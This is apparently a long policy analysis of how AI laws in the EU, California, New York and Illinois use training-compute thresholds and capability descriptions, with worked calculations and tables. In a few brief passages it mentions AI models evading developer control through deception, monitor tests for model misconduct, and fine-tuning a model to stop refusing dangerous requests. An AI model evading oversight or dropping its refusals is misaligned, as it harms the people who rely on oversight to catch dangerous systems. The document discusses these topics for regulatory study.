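6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

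This is below both lines. The second calculation requires care because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, and entering that number would give about 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well above the EU line. The guidelines define *P* as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

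The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak operations per second and *U* the average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, this comes to about 10^23.

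The same method can be used to estimate the size of a training run at the US threshold of 10^26 operations. For Nvidia's faster H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, again with 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, the run would need about 56 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. At $1.78 per chip-hour, it would cost $100 million. If New York had kept its cost floor, any fall in the rental price below $1.78 would have exempted some runs just above 10^26 operations from the law, even with no change to the models or the statutory text.

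Both methods depend on assumptions, especially before training. Utilisation is hard to predict, and a developer who expects 40 percent instead of 50 gets a total one-fifth lower. The Commission asks for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and a record of the assumptions behind it. With an estimate of 8 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the EU threshold. The definitions in the state laws include no method of estimation and no margin of error.

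Developers also report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking them. There is also little public information to check them against. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) noted that among companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The study, prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

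### Which operations count

The formula 6 × P × D describes a single pass over the data. Modern training also includes generating artificial data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning. The EU Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and Erben and colleagues expected that word to cause measurement problems. They proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

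The Commission's general rule goes further, covering all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the others. Under SB 53, which deals with the question in one sentence, the total includes compute for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

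| Activity | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 line | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
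| Training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

These differences can decide whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. Under the EU's counting rules, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If only the activities named in SB 53 count, the total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model in California. A regulator could argue that producing training data is part of the "computing for the original training run", a reading the text allows but does not require.

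Distillation also benefits partly from the EU's exclusions. A provider may ignore the compute that trained the teacher, but if the teacher's outputs are private synthetic data, the compute used to generate them counts. Generation requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B produced a trillion tokens for a student, the student's total would rise by about 8 × 10^23 operations. This is roughly 2 percent of the teacher's training compute, so a capable student can stay far below 10^25.

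The Commission uses two meanings of training compute. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider counts cumulative compute. To decide whether the model meets the 10^23 FLOP threshold for being general-purpose, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model trained on large amounts of synthetic data can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

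The cumulative total can keep growing after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. For example, a provider might use 8 × 10^24 operations in pre-training and then 10^24 in each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The third round would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. Providers must therefore estimate the total before pre-training and keep monitoring it afterwards.

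### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build on models that others trained. Lawmakers have to decide whether these companies take on a developer's duties, and how much of the original training compute counts as theirs.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties cover only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the obligations for models with systemic risk. The rule does not apply to the original provider, whose own changes never count as creating a new model.

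The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data costs more compute on a larger model. If both training runs follow the formula above, the parameters cancel out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original.

The rule then limits how much more data a company can train a model on without becoming a provider. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 5.2 trillion further tokens, a third of the original 15.6 trillion. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might be large enough to qualify and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

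The stated aim of the one-third threshold was to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but compute is a poor guide to systemic risk. A short fine-tuning run that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could use far less than 1 percent of the original compute, so the company that released the modified model would normally stay below the threshold.

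Anyone who modifies a model and neither knows nor can estimate its original training compute must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A third of Llama's actual total is about 1.3 × 10^25, almost four times as much. If Meta had published nothing from which to estimate the total, companies modifying Llama would have reached the cutoff with much less compute.

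California has no one-third rule, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) leaves it unclear whether fine-tuning can make a company a frontier developer. Suppose Company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and releases it openly, and Company B fine-tunes it with 10^22. The modified model appears to be a frontier model, because the statute adds the original training run to later fine-tuning. Company B is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has "used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications for one.

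On a narrow reading, only Company B's own 10^22 operations count, so it is not a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the technical specifications include the rule that adds the original run to any fine-tuning. Company A's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then count toward Company B's total, and Company B would become a frontier developer even though its own training run used one ten-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, although the strictest duties would still depend on its revenue.

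The narrow reading fits the statute better. If Company B inherited the original compute, anybody who trained a frontier model would automatically have used enough computing power, and the second part of the definition would add nothing. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The counting rule's wording supports the broad reading, because it refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company built that model.

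However, the narrow reading can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer when two companies share the work. Suppose that Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and Company B adds 2 × 10^25. The final model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. Neither is therefore a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on the model. In the EU, Company B would also escape the one-third rule, since it added only 22 percent of the original compute, but Company A's model would already be at nine times the EU threshold.

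New York's amended act repeats California's definition of a frontier developer and therefore its ambiguity. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is worded slightly differently. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of that term. This wording does not depend on how much power that person has used, which leaves more room for the broad reading. A company that fine-tunes an open model could therefore have a stronger defence in California than in Illinois, even though the threshold is the same.

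California's legislature had considered a clearer rule for fine-tuned models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have covered a new model if its developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this threshold is close to the EU's one-third rule. For an original model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's threshold would rise to 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

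## Why capability moves away from a fixed compute figure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish added that many of the totals were far lower and that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's compute use. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Some of the strongest models of 2026 therefore appear to fall outside the legal definitions of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois.

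The disclosure does not identify the models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, commented under backslashN's post that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably could have too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used fewer. McCandlish also spoke only of released models. Anthropic had at least three unreleased ones between August and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's capability measure.

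In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour and that of Opus 4.6, released a year later, at about 12 hours. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, this roughly twelvefold increase happened entirely below the US threshold.

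### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding data, model designs and training methods that give the same performance for less computation. Suppose that reaching some fixed level of ability takes C₀ operations today and that methods become *g* times as efficient every year. After *t* years, the same ability takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

With *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later, which is below both the EU and US thresholds. A model trained at that point with 10^26 operations is as strong as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 at the start.

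A common estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed language models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means *g* is about 2.8, and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.3. A legislator would need to know where in that interval the true value lies:

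| Yearly efficiency gain, g | Operations needed after three years for what first took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions whether one number can describe this progress. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The paper's tests of individual innovations in small models, combined with estimates from the literature, explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the missing gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. If later innovations behave the same way, a company with a small budget gets less from them than the formula predicts, and dangerous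 abilities will spread to very small training runs more slowly than the middle row of the table suggests. Models just below the threshold would still benefit almost as much as those just above it.

Estimates for 2026 are rougher. Nesov guesses that training improvements from that year multiply effective compute by about three, and that Fable 5 was trained before them, using about 3 × 10^26 operations. If so, matching Fable 5 with the new methods would take about 10^26 operations, the US threshold. Another year at *g* = 3 would lower that to about 3.3 × 10^25.

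According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research. In that case *g* would rise. If it were 3, 4 and 5 in three successive years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 60 instead of 27.

If *g* were steady, legislators could divide their threshold by it every year. Epoch AI, in a 2025 analysis written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, accepts that periodic updates would be enough if only pre-training efficiency were changing. But developers now improve models by several other methods, which yield different amounts of capability per operation. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, so no single compute figure separates strong models from weak ones.

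### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, more pre-training consistently produced stronger models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did not follow that pattern. It was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which likely used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of this gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI nonetheless judges that using the same extra compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

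The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised its R1-Zero model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, DeepSeek V3. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so reinforcement learning brought the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold.

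On the day of McCandlish's disclosure, Kaplan published data that show the same effect across several models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. Lower loss means better prediction of text. The capability index is Anthropic's.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
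| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. It has clearly the lowest loss of the four, but it scores below both o1 and o3 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss summarises what a developer got out of pre-training, though it is not the same as compute, since better data can also lower it. A rule based only on pre-training would treat GPT-4.5 as the most capable model in the table.

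The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation equal weight. Two developers might each use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. If one adds 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, its total is 9.5 × 10^25. If the other adds 2 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, its total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's statute would cover only the second model, although the o1 example suggests that the first would be stronger.

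This distortion should shrink as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of the total. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Even tenfold growth every five months is about 250-fold a year, which no developer could sustain for long. By McCandlish's figure, which includes reinforcement learning, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were still below 10^26. Counting the later stages of training is reasonable, but it would not bring these models under the state laws.

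### Computation after training

A compute threshold doesn't count inference compute, which affects both a model's test scores and what users can achieve with it. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that when results are easy to check, AI systems often finish work that would take a leading specialist months or even years. This requires custom scaffolding and a lot of inference compute, but still costs far less than the human work.

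Such an effort is tiny by the standards of training. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and produces a billion tokens while working on one very hard task. At two operations per parameter per token, the task takes

2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 operations.

A user could attempt 500,000 such tasks before the total reached 10^26 operations. If one of them were an attack on a power company's network, the statute's compute threshold would not help identify the model.

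Lawmakers could add a threshold for inference compute, as some defenders of compute thresholds have proposed, but a total across all of a model's users would mostly measure its popularity. If 100 million people each asked the same model for a 1,000-token answer, the answers would take 2 × 10^22 operations, a hundred times as many as the single hard task. A limit on each task would reflect the danger better. But users decide how long to run a model, and if anyone can download it, the developer can't know how long they run it.

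Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

Developers do not always publish enough to show how much of a gain comes from inference. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* quotes a proposal by the researcher Noam Brown that laboratories plot benchmark results against tokens, cost or time, or at least report the inference budget behind each score. Mowshowitz wants safety evaluators to keep adding compute until adding more makes little difference. A regulator who compared two models without knowing their inference budgets might think a difference came from training when it came from running one model for longer.

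### Distillation and reuse

A developer can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one by distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^27 operations, the student would need 3 × 10^25, well below the US threshold. The ratio may not apply to current models, because DistilBERT was a small model for a narrower set of language tasks, but developers still use distillation. Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

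Most rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, although it is usually by far the largest part of the compute behind the student's ability. The compute used to build graders and training environments is also easy to miss. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the compute used to build such graders goes uncounted. Kimi K2's developers used AI to write whole training environments for the model, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. How useful such environments are for training has little to do with how much compute went into writing them.

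Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5. If so, a model below 10^26 would get some of its ability from a model that may be above it, and a new company with the same compute budget but no such model to distill could not expect the same result. The December disclosure would then be weaker evidence that everyone can now reach frontier ability with less compute, but it would still be just as strong evidence that a single model's compute total is a poor guide to what that model can do.

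*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to preserve or raise capability while using less training compute, including fine-tuning, extra inference, model reuse and model expansion. In model expansion, a developer starts with the trained parameters of a small model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Suppose the small model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the expansion took 7 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but a developer who treated the expanded model as a new one would report only 7 × 10^25, and may then be exempt from a rule that applies above 10^26.

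Reuse also makes it harder to say where a training run begins and ends. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training existing models and release versions along the way. If so, a developer could release several products from one model, the early ones below the threshold and the later ones above it, with only small differences between successive versions.

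### Ordinary models cross the line

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. Companies keep buying more and faster chips, so they can train less remarkable models with amounts of compute that only the leaders once used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

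A run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100-hours under the European Commission's assumptions. 200,000 chips, or one percent of the world's stock, could finish such a run in about 12 days and complete 31 of them in a year.

The number of models above the compute thresholds has grown. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. Its *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Few of the later models are likely to be among the most capable at the time of their release.

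The December disclosure casts some doubt on such counts, because they depend on outsiders' estimates when developers keep their totals secret. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he considered a total four times lower, 7.5 × 10^25. This plausible correction would move the whole series from above the US line of 10^26 to below it. Forecasts based on spending trends could be wrong in the same way if developers use more of their compute for experiments, inference or reinforcement learning than forecasters assume. The 2025 projections may therefore overstate how many models will exceed 10^26, even if they are right about the general direction.

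Changes in hardware can also push a model over the compute threshold. Chips perform more operations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas the new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. The statutes count operations regardless of how many bits each one handles. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips, at the same utilisation, could turn a run of 3 × 10^25 operations into one of 1.3 × 10^26 without using more chip-hours. The resulting model would probably be better, but by less than the increase in the legal total suggests.

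In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and reports Sacks's concern that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

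McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed line of 10^25, and any that were "considerably" lower were closer to it. A threshold far below the largest training runs can therefore be quite close to capable models. Sacks's concern about small companies is harder to dismiss, because a fixed line at 10^25 would catch more of them every year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered that many of the rules the company favoured exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). An exemption based on revenue would protect a start-up from the costs however dangerous its model was.

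Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too low to single out the largest training runs and too high to catch every model with a given level of ability. Suppose the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's 2025 range for pre-training, while training efficiency triples each year. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to about 9 × 10^27 to keep its position relative to the largest runs. It would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24, about 2,500 times lower, to track the level of ability that 10^26 operations first produced. Before revising the figure, lawmakers therefore have to decide whether they want to regulate the leading developers or any model that reaches a certain level of danger.

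### Compute as a first filter

Critics raised many of these problems before the state laws passed. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Defenders accepted much of the criticism. Heim and Koessler (2024), for example, wanted regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely.

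Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, gives the fullest version of this defence. It concerns abilities that models may soon acquire, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon. It argues that because frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, new dangers would probably appear first in the largest training runs. Regulators could set a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, require tests of every model above it, and base restrictions only on the results. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold for the next generation.

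The essay's main argument against the critics is that without a filter, a law that relied on tests of dangerous ability would have to require them for every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Transformer judged other filters worse. The number of users, for example, tracks performance less closely than compute does and is known only after release.

Most of the practical case for a compute threshold still holds after the December disclosure. A developer can still estimate compute before training, and testing every model would still be expensive. But California may be moving toward broader testing anyway. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, published in November, for baseline standards covering all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment.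 If California adopted them, start-ups would bear some of the costs that the threshold was meant to spare them.

The disclosure does more damage to the assumption that the most capable models are always the ones with the most compute. A filter can let through harmless models, because the tests that follow will clear them, but the tests cannot find a dangerous model that never reaches them. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models above the line and *e* the chance that testing identifies one of them. The two stages together catch a share of

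s × e.

If *s* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9, they catch 54 percent. Perfect tests would raise this only to 60 percent. In 2024, defenders could reasonably assume that *s* was close to 1 for the abilities they meant. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have since advanced the frontier, so that assumption is no longer safe at the US threshold.

A dangerous ability may still appear first in a model above the compute threshold. If Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations, as Nesov thinks possible, a regulator testing them would have had early warning of what smaller models could do some months later. But this would change the threshold's purpose, because the regulator would be using large models to forecast the dangers of small ones. It would then need authority over the small models when the forecast came true, and the three state laws don't give it that authority over models below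 10^26.

The laws cover companies more reliably than individual models. In California, one frontier model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, so Anthropic would have duties under the statute if even one of its models had exceeded the threshold. Duties tied to the release of a frontier model would still not apply to its smaller models. A company efficient enough to keep every model below 10^26 would have none of these duties, however capable its models were, and it would not need to lie about its compute. Transformer thought it unlikely that a developer would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about the compute used.

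The essay anticipated that the link between compute and capability would weaken. It suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference, or copying versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with abilities similar to those above the threshold. McCandlish's figure shows that counting reinforcement learning would not have been enough to cover most of the 2026 Claude models, and inference is hard to turn into a threshold. Lowering the threshold would raise *s* but require more tests on ordinary models. The similar-abilities clause, which Transformer called "a bit of a fudge", could cover a capable model with any compute total, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as similar.

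## Capability descriptions written into law

The EU AI Act and several American texts describe what a dangerous model can do, as well as how much computation went into it. Better algorithms do not undermine such a description as they do a compute threshold, because it names the ability itself instead of a proxy. But whoever applies the description has to choose a test and decide what result shows that a model has the ability.

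### The EU's comparison with the most advanced models

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's website, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk in two cases. The first is when the model has "high-impact capabilities", judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities. The second case is when the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

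A provider has to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was trained with about 4 × 10^24. Its provider could not determine from that count whether the model has high-impact capabilities and would have to compare it with competing models.

Article 3(64) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines high-impact capabilities only as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Read strictly, this might cover only the best current model and any that equal it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) instead refers to "state-of-the-art" models at any given time, which suggests a leading group of unspecified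 size.

Unreleased models probably do not count towards the comparison. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. On that reading, Anthropic's unreleased model in November 2026 did not raise the standard for other developers, although it scored well above Fable 5.2.

Because the definition compares a model with the leading ones rather than with a fixed level of danger, the bar rises as the leaders improve. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far behind the best. The compute presumption partly makes up for this, since it continues to apply to a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations after rivals overtake it.

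### Designation by the Commission

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. The annex also covers the number of registered users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to it.

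The annex assigns no weights to its criteria. Suppose one model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, leads every benchmark but has few users, while another, trained with 9 × 10^24, is mediocre but has 50 million users. The Commission could argue for designating the first because of its capabilities and the second because of its impact. The public therefore could not infer from a designation alone that a model was unusually capable.

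The annex lists biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this part of the Act would probably not cover a specialised tool for designing toxins.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, these alerts notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, of models that may belong in the class. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties on providers began. The experts were still working out the scope of their initial work on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert.

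A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has reasons that arose after the decision. Progress by competitors might be such a reason, because the standard is relative. A model could then lose its designation without becoming less dangerous.

### Rebutting the presumption

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

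The timing makes this harder, because a developer usually knows before a large training run that the total will pass 10^25, so the two weeks can begin months before there is a finished model to test. At that point the developer can offer forecasts and results from smaller models, but no evaluation of the finished model.

The Act also leaves unclear what the provider has to disprove. The presumption concerns capabilities, while Article 52 requires arguments about risk. A provider with a large but weak model can reasonably argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider with a strong model would have to show that something else, such as a very restricted release, removed the risk.

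As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published any designation, any accepted rebuttal, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. It may have made unannounced decisions, and the article protects trade secrets. The AI Office is clearly treating some models as having systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and put additional questions to providers of such models. Those models probably qualified through the compute presumption, which would mean that no model has yet been classified under the capability wording alone.

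### Dangerous ability in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gave three examples of such risks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

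The order counted a model's dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to block them. This avoided one testing problem, because an evaluator would have had to disregard the refusals of a protected product such as Claude Fable. The minimum parameter count was less helpful because it excluded a distilled model with eight billion parameters, whatever that model could do.

In practice, the order's reporting requirement depended mostly on a compute threshold. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and applied a threshold of 10^26 operations until the department did so. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished.

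California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", a term built around the size of a possible disaster. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from the month in which Governor Newsom signed it, sets out the definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

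- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill separately defined "dangerous capabilities". According to the committee, legislators merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk while narrowing the bill. An evaluator can test an ability by examining the model, but to find a catastrophic risk, somebody also has to judge who might use the ability, what they would attempt and how much harm could follow. The definition gives figures for the harm but not for its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a developer and a prosecutor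 could disagree about whether the increase was "material".

The law covers only frontier models, which it identifies by a compute threshold rather than by catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the definition of that risk does not extend the law to efficient models below the compute threshold.

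### Three phrases and the tests that could show them

The table takes three descriptions from these texts and matches each with the closest existing evaluation.

| Phrase | Closest evaluation | Score that would count | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the barrier for non-experts | Uplift trial with novices | None set | The developer |
| Evading human oversight | Tests of whether monitors catch a model's misconduct | None set | The developer |
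| Matching the most advanced models | A set of general benchmarks | The score of a reference model, under one proposal | The provider; the Commission can overrule it |

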